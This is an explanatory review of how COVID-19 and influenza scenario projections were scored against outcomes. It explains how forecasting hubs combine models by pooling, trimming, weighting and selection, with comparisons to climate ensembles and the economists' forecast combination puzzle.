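A typical round sets two levels for each of two uncertain factors and collects projections for all four combinations. Round 19, which covers April 2025 to April 2026, concerned vaccination policy. *EpiNarrate* (2026) gives its scenario labels.

| | Campaign starts in mid-August | Campaign starts in late June |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups only | B | C |
| Everyone eligible | D | E |

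A fifth scenario, A, assumed no vaccination. Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026) report the combined results from eight teams in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination*. Scenario B would prevent 90,000 hospital admissions compared with A (95% interval 53,000 to 126,000). Vaccinating everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000. Starting early as well would prevent a further 15,000, but that interval runs from 3,000 extra admissions to 33,000 fewer, so the benefit is much less certain.

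A vaccine committee needs to know these differences between scenarios, but nobody can observe them, because at most one of the five scenarios can come true and probably none will exactly.

### Two reasons for a miss

A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because its scenario never happened. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two by adding and subtracting a quantity that nobody can observe, the outcome that would have followed if the scenario had come true:

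projection − actual outcome = (projection − outcome under the scenario) + (outcome under the scenario − actual outcome).

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the effect of the wrong assumption. The two can cancel. Suppose a scenario assumes that 80% of older people take a vaccine, and a model projects 60,000 hospital admissions. Only 70% take it, and hospitals admit 60,000 people, so the projection matches the outcome. If uptake had reached 80%, there would have been only 45,000 admissions. The model's projection was therefore 15,000 too high for its scenario, but lower uptake added 15,000 admissions and offset the error.

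### Which weeks to score

To reduce the effect of wrong assumptions, Howerton, Contamin and their co-authors scored only the scenarios and weeks that came closest to reality. They first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant came to account for more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. Such variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

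They then compared the remaining assumptions with vaccination records and with later research on the variants. If two scenarios assumed 70% and 80% vaccination coverage and the true figure was 78%, they kept the 80% scenario. In seven rounds they could not choose one scenario, often because no data existed to check an assumption, such as how well people complied with restrictions, so they kept two and weighted them equally. They excluded another 29 weeks because a key source of case and death counts shut down in March 2023. That left 292 weeks, 173 of them with two scenarios.

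The researchers also tested whether the scenarios had been sensibly chosen, by checking whether the truth fell between the two levels assumed for each uncertain factor. Of the 28 pairs of assumptions, they could check 19, and the truth fell within 14 of those. All five failures involved vaccination. In Round 16, for example, both scenarios assumed that more people would take the new booster than actually did.

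Even the closest scenario may be far from reality. If choosing the closest scenario removed most of the effect of wrong assumptions, and the models were well calibrated, the chosen scenarios and weeks should have scored better than the alternatives. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and forecast quantity, which suggests that some good scores were due to luck.

Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the 2023 evaluation, now advise against this method in most cases. They simulated 50 places with vaccination coverage between 30% and 50%, and two scenarios, one assuming 30% coverage and the other 50%. Scoring the scenario nearer to each place's actual coverage gave biased estimates of the models' errors, since even the nearer scenario could be off by as much as ten percentage points.

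Howerton and Lessler propose two alternatives. One is to use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under each scenario. For example, if states with higher coverage had fewer admissions, a statistical model can estimate a state's admissions at 50% coverage, and researchers can compare the projection with that estimate. The other is to rerun each model with the true coverage, measure its errors, and work out how they vary with coverage. In the simulation, the first method reproduced the true spread of errors in 10 of 20 tests and the second in 14. Howerton and Lessler still generally prefer the first, because rerunning a model fairly requires its builders to ignore everything they have learned since the original projection.

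Both alternatives require places that differ in the factor being tested, so they are promising for vaccine uptake but much less so for a new variant, which reaches every state within a few weeks.

*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) combines all four scenarios so that no one has to choose between them. For each quantile, it takes the median across the scenarios, so values of 20, 30, 50 and 100 give 40. Over ten rounds, the combined projections were well calibrated overall and generally better than those from the same calculation for single models. Comparing them with the actual outcome is a fair test of whether a round as a whole prepared its users for what happened, provided the scenarios were meant to span that outcome. It cannot show whether the models were right about the effect of a vaccine, because the method merges the scenarios a user would want to compare.

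### How the combined projections scored

The table gives the results for the selected weeks. The baseline assumes the latest weekly figure stays the same for the whole period. The last row compares the projections with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecasts made four weeks before each date.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, Hub's combination | 79% | 80% | 78% |
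| Coverage of 95% intervals, median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| WIS relative to the baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| WIS relative to the four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

These results strongly support combining models. The combined projection scored best in 19 of the 42 pairings of round and quantity, more than any single model, and ranked in the top three in 39. It was still overconfident, with about one outcome in five falling outside its 95% intervals, but for the typical single model more than half did.

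The ensemble's lead over the baseline is less impressive, since few people would expect case numbers to stay level for six months. Its relative WIS for cases also varied widely, from 0.14 in the best round to 3.33 in the worst. The four-week forecasts unsurprisingly scored better because they had much newer data for most of the period, although the projections had the benefit of a scenario chosen afterwards.

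Howerton and colleagues also tested whether the projections correctly predicted the direction of change. The combination's median correctly showed whether cases, admissions or deaths would rise, stay flat or fall 43% of the time, as often as the four-week forecasts did. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. But the median correctly predicted only 24% of the increases, which are when hospitals most need a warning.

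Pooling is part of the problem because it can flatten a wave when the models predict it at different times. Suppose three models all predict that weekly admissions will jump from 10,000 to 60,000, but each in a different month. Although every model predicts a wave, two of the three predict 10,000 in each of those months, so the pool's median stays near 10,000 throughout. The upper quantiles still reflect some of the predicted rise. The combination's 95% quantile caught 46% of the increases, but with more false alarms.

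### What new variants did to the projections

| Rounds | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Vaccine rollout and restrictions, with Alpha spreading | Missed the rise, then expected too long and large a wave |
| 6–7 | Vaccine uptake and Delta | Missed the timing and size of the wave; worst scores of any period |
| 11–12 | Omicron | Followed the wave closely for three months |
| 13 | Fading immunity and a possible new variant | Poor, with wide disagreement between models |
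| 14–16 | Boosters and variants that evade immunity | Roughly right about the size of later waves, less so about timing |

The projections from the Delta rounds failed even though the scenarios' range for how easily Delta spreads contained most later estimates. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people relaxing their precautions when cases were low in early summer. The scenarios did not specify these things in enough detail, so modelers had to make their own assumptions about them. The projections still indicated that Delta would probably cause a resurgence.

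For the Omicron rounds, the teams had early data from South Africa, and the variant infected people so readily despite earlier immunity that differences between states mattered less. Among the rounds that no new variant cut short, only these had projections that beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions.

### Why the Hub pools its models and trims the extremes

The Hub had to choose a combination method before it had many results to judge by. From Round 4 on, it used a linear pool instead of quantile averaging, because its organizers thought the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic and wanted to preserve the differences between the models' projections.

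In the earlier study of pooling methods, Howerton and colleagues used a simulated outbreak among 1,000 people to show when each method works. Two of four models assumed that recovered people stay immune, and the other two assumed that immunity fades after about 26 weeks. If immunity fades, the disease either dies out after 500 to 1,000 infections or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000 infections in a year. Quantile averaging gave a high probability to totals between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between those two outcomes. The pool had a better CRPS than quantile averaging in 84% of simulated futures.

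For the height of the peak, however, quantile averaging performed best in 54% of the simulated futures, and in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The first wave is the largest and passes before immunity fades, so the models disagreed about the peak only because they assumed different transmission rates. All the simulated futures followed assumptions within the models' range, but real epidemics may not.

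Disagreement should therefore widen the combined forecast when each model assumes a single answer to an open question and those answers differ. It should not widen the forecast when the models are noisy estimates of the same number, or when an outlier comes from a data error. The choice of combination method also matters less when every model already accounts for both answers. When all four simulated models assigned equal probability to lasting and fading immunity, the two methods produced similar forecasts.

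*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* reports that individual COVID-19 models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result, measured by the width of the middle 50% of the distribution. This uncertainty can change a decision. For a county with 200 hospital beds, two strategies had similar median peaks, but one had a 34% chance of exceeding capacity and the other 11%.

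A plain pool can also be too wide. If all the models are well calibrated but differ, their pool is underconfident, and one extreme model can make it much wider. The Hub therefore trims the highest and lowest probabilities from its pool. In the simulated outbreak, the trimmed pool beat the plain one in 69% of futures after the researchers added a fifth model with an extreme transmission rate. On the Hub's real projections, the trimmed pool scored better than both the plain pool and the median of the quantiles.

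Trimming can also remove a correct warning. Suppose one of six models gives a 90% chance that weekly admissions will pass 100,000 and the other five give 0%. The plain pool puts the chance at 15% and the trimmed pool at zero. If a second model also gives 90%, the trimmed pool gives 22.5%. In a round with four teams, trimming leaves two probabilities at each value, so the result is the median of the four. Since the trimmed pool was already overconfident, the argument for trimming depends on its better overall score, not its coverage.

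### A later round checked against events

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares a newer round of projections with what happened. Nine teams made projections for the period from April 2024 to April 2025 under six scenarios, which combined three vaccination policies with two rates at which the virus evolves to evade immunity. The Hub again combined the teams' projections using a trimmed pool.

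All six scenarios put the main peak between December and mid-January, but the larger wave came in August 2024 and the winter wave was small. Loo and colleagues think the scenarios' assumption of a constant rate of immune escape partly caused the error, because a variant that evaded immunity well spread that summer and one that evaded it poorly spread in winter. Every team had the same instructions, so reweighting the models would have done little to correct the error. Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, report a similar error a year earlier, when their projections captured the combined peak of the three diseases but not COVID-19's several waves.

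Coverage was much better than in the first rounds. In the scenarios that matched the actual policy of recommending vaccination for everyone, the 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of outcomes. But the intervals were wide; in one of those scenarios, the interval for the year's total ran from 17,000 to 98,000 deaths. Too few hospitals reported admissions between May and November 2024 to allow a full national check of the admissions projections.

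The projected benefit of vaccination was less uncertain than the projected total number of admissions. With fast immune escape, vaccinating everyone would prevent 104,000 admissions (interval 55,000 to 153,000), whereas total admissions could range from 400,000 to 1.2 million. If a model overestimates admissions under both policies, much of its error cancels in the difference. The interval for the benefit is also narrower because it describes the average effect across models. Loo and colleagues expect the relative benefits to hold despite the mistimed peak, but they acknowledge that immunity from the summer wave may have made the autumn vaccine less useful than projected.

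### Why performance weights are hard to justify

Typical single models are very overconfident, but giving the better ones more weight is difficult because a model's score on the scenario closest to reality is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others. For example, two models might both correctly project 50,000 admissions at the actual vaccine uptake of 70%. For an uptake of 50%, one projects 55,000 and the other 80,000, when the truth would have been 78,000. Both models get the same score, but only the second is useful for judging what the vaccination campaign achieved.

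There were also few rounds to learn from. Many weekly scores within a round come from the same wave, so the 292 weeks amount to far fewer than 292 independent tests. The teams changed their models from round to round, and the questions changed too. A model that handled the first vaccine rollout well in early 2021 might have had no special skill at projecting fading immunity in 2022. The FluSight Network, by contrast, had the same models and questions every season.

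Climate scientists have the same basic problem, because the world may not follow the emissions path a model assumed. They can correct for wrong emissions fairly simply, as Hausfather and colleagues did, because global warming depends closely on the extra heating from greenhouse gases. Hospital admissions do not respond so simply to vaccination, since each infection prevented also prevents others, and enough immunity can stop an outbreak. Climate scientists can also test one version of a model on decades of past climate before using it for several emissions paths.

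Epidemiologists can check their projections against outcomes much sooner than climate scientists can. The Hub's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, even in weeks chosen because the scenario assumptions were realistic. These early results support the IPCC's caution in calling the climate models' 90% range only "likely".

### Weighting simulated epidemics as data arrive

One recent method updates projections without needing a long record for each model. As *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* explains, a model can generate any number of simulated trajectories, each a possible course of the epidemic. Teams usually reduce these to weekly quantiles, which loses the shape of individual waves.

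In *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) kept the trajectories from the Hub's sister project for influenza and, as admissions data arrived, selected those that fitted best. The selection also gives each scenario a probability. If two scenarios start with 1,000 trajectories each, and 300 from the first and 100 from the second are selected, the first has a probability of 75%.

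In the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, the selected trajectories predicted admissions more accurately than the original combination, and the method identified the most likely scenarios early in the epidemic. The gain in accuracy was partly to be expected, because the updated version used data from part of the season and the original did not. The method also beat a baseline at short-range forecasting, but only in a retrospective test, and the CDC's plain median usually beats a baseline too. Selection can correct the balance between the trajectories the teams supplied, but it cannot add a summer wave if none of them contains one.

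## When weights beat a plain average

The nine cases differ in the number of models, the length of the record and how soon anyone can check a forecast. The last column compares each weighted combination with a plain average or median, except where noted.

| Case | Models | Record used for weights | Outcome known | Weights | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal climate | 2 | Up to 40 years | Within months | Fixed, by place | Hindcasts | Better with 40 years, worse with under 20 |
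| Warming to 2100 | 33 | 35 years | Not for decades | Accuracy and independence | Perfect-model, 27 older models | Median gain 12–22%, but worse in about 15% of tests |
| European climate | Varied between 5 methods | 1860–2014 | Not for decades | Weights or rescaling | Blind perfect-model, 125 runs | Better than unadjusted models for temperature, not for rainfall |
| IPCC warming estimate | CMIP6 and an emulator | Measured warming and other evidence | Not for decades | Fixed shares | None yet possible | Lower and narrower than the raw models |
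| Yearly global temperature | 20 | Up to 108 years | Each year | Dynamic | One-year-ahead forecasts | Squared error 10% lower |
| Influenza before 2020 | 21 | 7 seasons | Within weeks | Fixed, by type of target | One live season | Better, but the plain average used other models |
| COVID-19 cases and deaths (US) | 10 best of about 40 | 12 weeks | Within weeks, then revised | Dynamic | Ten months with methods fixed | Better for deaths, worse for cases |
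| Influenza admissions | 4–31 a week | 2–6 weeks | Within weeks, then revised | Dynamic | Three past seasons | Mixed |
| COVID-19 scenarios | 4–9 | Few comparable rounds | Only if a scenario nearly comes true | Equal, extremes trimmed | Selected weeks of 14 rounds | No trained version to compare |

Twelve weeks of data were enough for weighting to improve forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, but fewer than 20 years were not enough for weighting two seasonal climate models. The length of the record therefore does not explain these results by itself.

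### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long had the same mixed results with weighting. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits James Stock and Mark Watson with naming the puzzle in 2004, after simple combinations had repeatedly outperformed sophisticated ones. This is puzzling because equal weights are one possible choice of weights, so the best weights can never do worse than equal weights.

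A plain average of forecasts often beats a weighted one, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating the weights from a limited record. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out how much this error reduces the accuracy of the combined forecast.

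As in the calculation for seasonal forecasts, equal weights on two unbiased models raise the error variance by D²(w − ½)² above its minimum, where w is the best weight on one model and D is the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasts. An estimated weight instead raises it by D² times the weight's squared standard error, provided the estimate is right on average and unrelated to the models' next errors. Both increases are proportional to D², so estimating the weight gives a lower error variance than equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

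If the two models' errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the best weight on the first model is 0.5475, which is 0.0475 above an equal weight. The standard error of a weight estimated by regression from n past forecasts is about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 110 forecasts for the standard error to fall to the size of that difference. The table repeats the calculation for models that differ more, assuming normally distributed errors.

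| Standard deviations of the errors | Best weight on model 1 | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights | Independent past forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.548 | 0.553 | about 110 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.590 | 0.610 | about 30 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.692 | 0.813 | about 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.250 | about 4 |

A seasonal forecaster gets one summer a year, so she would need more than a century of hindcasts to exploit the 10% difference in the first row at a single place. She would lose little by ignoring it, because the best weights would reduce the error variance by less than 1%. Claeskens and colleagues quote Smith and Wallis, who similarly concluded that the difference behind the puzzle in one of their examples was too small to matter in practice.

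### Cheaper weights and more models

Smith and Wallis also support Bates and Granger's simpler inverse-error weights, which ignore the correlations between models' errors. These weights are somewhat less accurate in principle, but their estimates vary much less from sample to sample. For two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, including the correlation in the formula makes the squared standard error of the estimated weight about six times as large.

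Claeskens and colleagues simulated both methods a million times, with 30 past values to learn from. When the two models were equally good, weights from the full formula usually raised the error variance by 3% to 4% compared with equal weights, and inverse-error weights raised it by about 1% at most. When one model was much better, equal weights gave a variance of 2.71, the full formula 2.28 and inverse-error weights 2.32, so the simpler inverse-error method achieved most of the full formula's improvement.

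*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar pattern with three models on a range of forecasting tasks. Inverse-error weights had a lower average error than equal weights and a much milder worst case. The weights were nearly equal on almost every task and differed substantially only where one model was clearly better.

*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a formula for how much error increases as models are added. Fitting weights for m models by regression on T past forecasts makes the error variance higher than with the best possible weights by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. For DEMETER's seven seasonal models and 22 past forecasts, the increase is 6/22, or 27%. For the 20 models of yearly global temperature, it is still about 18% after 108 years, which helps explain why regression did worse than the plain average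 there.

Estimating weights is worthwhile only if the best weights would gain enough to outweigh such drawbacks, and Elliott and Liao argue that they seldom do. In a long-running survey of American economic forecasters, they found 6,648 groups of three who had all forecast economic growth in the same 40 or more quarters. Plain averaging beat estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters were similarly accurate and tended to err in the same direction, so unequal weights could add little accuracy.

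Elliott and Liao then generated random sets of equally accurate forecasters with errors like these. With seven forecasters and 100 past forecasts, the best weights almost never improved accuracy enough to offset the error from estimating them. With 200 past forecasts, they still failed to do so in 90% of the sets.

This argument applies only partly to climate science and epidemiology, because it depends on the forecasters being equally skilled. The COVID-19 death models had relative WIS values from about 0.6 to well over 1, and one of the four models that Wanders and Wood combined was poor enough to spoil their plain average. When models differ this much in skill, weights have more chance to improve on a plain average.

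A simpler remedy is to drop some forecasters and average the rest equally. Elliott and Liao show that this is the best combination when a plain average does worst under their assumptions. In one simulation with eight forecasters, only two of whom should have received any weight, the squared error was 1.74 for the plain average, 1.61 for regression weights and 1.53 for the average of whichever group had done best in the past. When seven of the eight should have received equal weight, the plain average was best, at 1.16, compared with 1.23 for regression weights and 1.21 for the selected group. Dropping the climate models that warm too much and averaging the others is a similar approach.

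### Whether past skill persists

The threshold assumes that the best weight stays the same. If it changes, the estimated weight has a second source of error, which a longer record doesn't reduce. Weights that lag behind these changes can do worse than equal weights, as they did in forecasts of COVID-19 cases.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists such breaks among the other explanations economists have proposed. Another is that many forecasts contain little information about the outcome, which makes the best weights nearly equal. Seasonal rainfall forecasts for much of the world's land are probably an example.

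Claeskens and colleagues add that a combination can be biased even when none of its models is. This happens when the estimated weight is correlated with the gap between the models' next forecasts, so that a model tends to have a high weight when its forecast is high. At the end of the Delta wave, for example, Karlen-pypm had a high weight in the case forecasts when its own forecast was high.

A shorter training window lets the weights respond to changes sooner but makes them noisier. For two similar models with uncorrelated errors, the standard error of the weight is about 0.14 with 12 independent outcomes, 0.20 with six and 0.35 with two. A forecaster can partly avoid this trade-off by fitting one set of weights to data from many places.

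That may explain one pattern in the influenza admissions. Two-week weights beat the plain median in all three seasons for the states, where each week adds about 50 outcomes, but not for the national total, where each week adds only one. Neighbouring states' outcomes are related, but 50 of them still provide more information than one. Frutos and colleagues note that the weights shifted considerably within each season, and compare this to the COVID-19 case forecasts, whose best models also kept changing.

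The FluSight Network's weights changed too, but much more slowly. Reich and colleagues recalculated them after the unusual 2017/18 season. One model joined the eight that already had noticeable weight in the weekly forecasts, and three joined the six that had it in the seasonal forecasts. The models that had done badly that winter lost the most weight.

Persistence means something different in climate projections, because a model's projection for 2090 can't be scored in time to adjust its weight. Instead, models that match the past better must also project the future better. The evidence for this link is fairly good for temperature and poor for European rainfall.

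### Testing on model worlds and in real time

ClimWIP improved the projection in about 85% of its perfect-model tests, which is good evidence that past and future behavior are linked across the models. But such tests can't detect errors that all the models share, and they supply complete and correct data. Epidemic forecasters have to set weights despite late reports, missing forecasts and counts that may change the next week.

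Real-time scoring includes all of these problems and compares the forecast with the real world, but it covers very few separate events. Suppose weights that work beat a plain average in 70% of seasons, and useless ones do so in 50%. A single winning season, such as the FluSight Network's, then multiplies the odds that the weights work by only 1.4.

Retrospective tests on real data provide more seasons, but Ray and colleagues warn that they can overstate the accuracy of weights trained on corrected data. Results can also mislead when researchers choose the method after seeing them. Weighted forecasts of COVID-19 cases beat the plain median while the researchers were developing their methods, but did worse than the median after they had finalized those methods. None of the climate tests included a similar check against real outcomes, although O'Reilly's blind test came closest.

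Standard significance tests can miss a real advantage of fitted weights over equal ones. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two models whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, so equal weights were clearly wrong. They fitted the weights on half the data and tested them on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the advantage of the fitted weights less than half the time. The caution about DelSole and colleagues' seasonal test therefore also applies to the other cases where researchers found no significant difference.

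Frazier and colleagues attribute the forecast combination puzzle to the usual two-step procedure, in which forecasters fit each model first and then the weights. They show that fitting the models and weights together, to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible, can avoid the puzzle. A forecasting hub cannot easily do this because it receives finished forecasts from separate teams. In climate science, refitting 33 models every time the weights change is impractical.

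### How much shared errors cost

Weights and averaging both matter less when all the models make the same mistakes. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Carson Dudley and Marisa Eisenberg calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models in one-week-ahead forecasts of American COVID-19 cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within clusters was 0.82, and some pairs exceeded 0.95. They conclude that the hub had a few families of models rather than dozens of independent ones.

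To show the effect of this, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 unbiased models, each with an absolute error 5% below the baseline's. They calculate that if the errors were independent, the average of the models would have a relative error of 0.95/28, or 0.03. The correct figure is 0.95/√28, or 0.18, because averaging N independent models divides the variance of the error by N, but absolute error is proportional to the standard deviation, which falls only by a factor of √N.

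The formula for correlated errors gives the other cases.

| Correlation between errors | Relative error of the average of 28 models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 |

Their main point survives the correction, since a correlation of 0.6 removes most of the possible benefit.

The real ensemble for COVID-19 deaths had a relative error of 0.66, and the median model had 0.87. If 28 equally good models each had a relative error of 0.87, and their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average would have a relative error of 0.68, close to the real result. The agreement is partly luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the relative errors from forecasts of deaths, and the real models were biased and varied in quality.

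A correlation of 0.6 also does not prove the models were alike. Elliott and Liao separate a forecaster's own error from the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. If unpredictable events account for 60% of every model's error variance, the errors will have a correlation of 0.6 even if the models have nothing in common. No new model could remove this unpredictable error. The clusters are better evidence of duplication, because unpredictable events affect every model and cannot alone explain why some pairs are much more alike than others.

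Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that hubs first combine similar models into clusters, then combine the clusters. Suppose eight models are identical and a ninth is equally accurate but has unrelated errors. A plain average of the nine has 80% of a single model's error variance. Averaging the eight first, then averaging the result with the ninth, reduces it to 50%. ClimWIP's independence correction has the same purpose. But hubs have to identify the clusters from past errors, and Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge that correlations can change over time and between targets.

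CMIP is an ensemble of opportunity, made up of whatever models research centres contribute, so it is too generous to describe climate science as a field that already designs its ensembles for diversity.

### What a model adds

Hub organizers who want models with different errors need a way to measure each model's contribution. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) proposes two. The simpler method removes a model from the ensemble and records how much worse the combined forecast becomes. The other measures the effect of adding the model to every possible subset of the other models and averages the results. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's proceeds among its members.

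For example, three models might forecast 96, 94 and 108 hospital admissions when the outcome is 100. Their mean is 99.3, with a squared error of 0.4.

| Model | Forecast | Its own squared error | Squared error of the mean without it | Gain from including it | Average gain over subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 16 | 1 | 0.6 | 18.0 |
| B | 94 | 36 | 4 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| C | 108 | 64 | 25 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

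Model C improves the ensemble the most, despite being the least accurate, because it is the only model whose forecast is too high. Adding model A, the most accurate, to the other two barely helps because their errors already nearly cancel. A scores higher in the average over subsets because that average also includes smaller ensembles. For example, adding A to C alone reduces the squared error from 64 to 4.

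A model whose errors differ from the others' can also remain a useful addition even when it is less accurate. Suppose a hub has two models, each with an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of their average is 0.95. Adding a third model with the same error variance and the same correlation with both reduces it only to 0.93. Adding a model with twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors instead reduces it to 0.64. This less accurate model would remain the better addition until its error variance reached 4.6.

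In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts, Kim and colleagues found a real case like the first example. For the week ending December 25, 2021, the four-week-ahead forecast from CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had a WIS of 123, compared with 20 for Karlen-pypm. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the least accurate of nine models but improved their average the most, because all the other forecasts were too low.

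Such weeks are exceptions, and accurate models usually contribute more. Kim and colleagues also compared ten models over 109 weeks in all 50 states, using a plain mean. The table shows four of them, and the gain is how much including each model lowered the ensemble's WIS.

| Model | WIS | Gain from including it |
|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | −0.21 |
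| USC-SIkJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 |

Karlen-pypm was slightly less accurate than the most accurate model but improved the ensemble more, even though the researchers penalized it for missing forecasts. USC-SIkJalpha improved the ensemble, while the more accurate MOBS-GLEAM_COVID made it slightly worse. For five of the ten models, dropping that model alone would have improved the mean.

These measures depend on which other models are present, so a valuable model can become redundant when a similar one joins. They also depend on how the hub combines its forecasts, and Kim and colleagues used a mean instead of the median that the hubs prefer. The subset method becomes impractical as models are added, because the number of subsets grows from about 1,000 with ten models to 268 million with 28.

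*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) provides both methods as an R package. The package works with the data format that many forecasting hubs share, and can combine forecasts using a mean, a median or a linear pool. Users can also choose how the subset method weights subsets. In the three-model example, each subset size has the same total weight. If every subset had equal weight instead, A and C would each get 23.9 and B would get 19.2.

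When all the models err in the same direction, the most accurate one helps the mean most. In one of the package's examples, three models forecast 1,052, 1,072 and 1,226 influenza admissions in Texas for a week in November 2022, and the outcome was 1,929. Including the highest forecast, which was the most accurate, reduced the error of the mean by 55 admissions, while including either of the others increased it.

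### How many models are enough

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, tested how an ensemble's size affects its accuracy. They used US forecasts of influenza-like illness, influenza admissions, and COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths, with 15 to 23 regularly submitted models for each. They built every possible equally weighted ensemble of each size. Every ensemble of four or more models beat the baseline, so they advise hubs to recruit at least four.

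Beyond that, adding models mainly made an ensemble's score more predictable. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2% but narrowed the range of the middle half of ensembles' scores by 57%. The small gain is about what the formula predicts when models share errors, since a correlation of 0.6 between their errors gives a 3% reduction in typical error. Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because larger groups drawn from the same 21 models have more members in common.

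Fox and colleagues then compared two ways of selecting models by past performance. Choosing the models with the best individual scores beat a random group of the same size 63% of the time, and only 33% of the time in one of the five datasets. Choosing the group whose combined forecast had scored best beat a random group 88% of the time. The second method beat the first at about 90% of group sizes, by an average of 6%. The best individual models probably tend to resemble one another, so averaging them helps less.

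Four models chosen as a group did about as well as the hub's published ensemble of all the submitted models, and adding more models often made the forecast worse. This is a strong result, because 21 models can form 5,985 groups of four, and the one with the best past scores could easily have been lucky. But the method needs a track record for the same models, which a hub lacks at the start of a new epidemic. A small group is also vulnerable when a team leaves, as the team behind LNQ-ens1 did just before the Delta wave.
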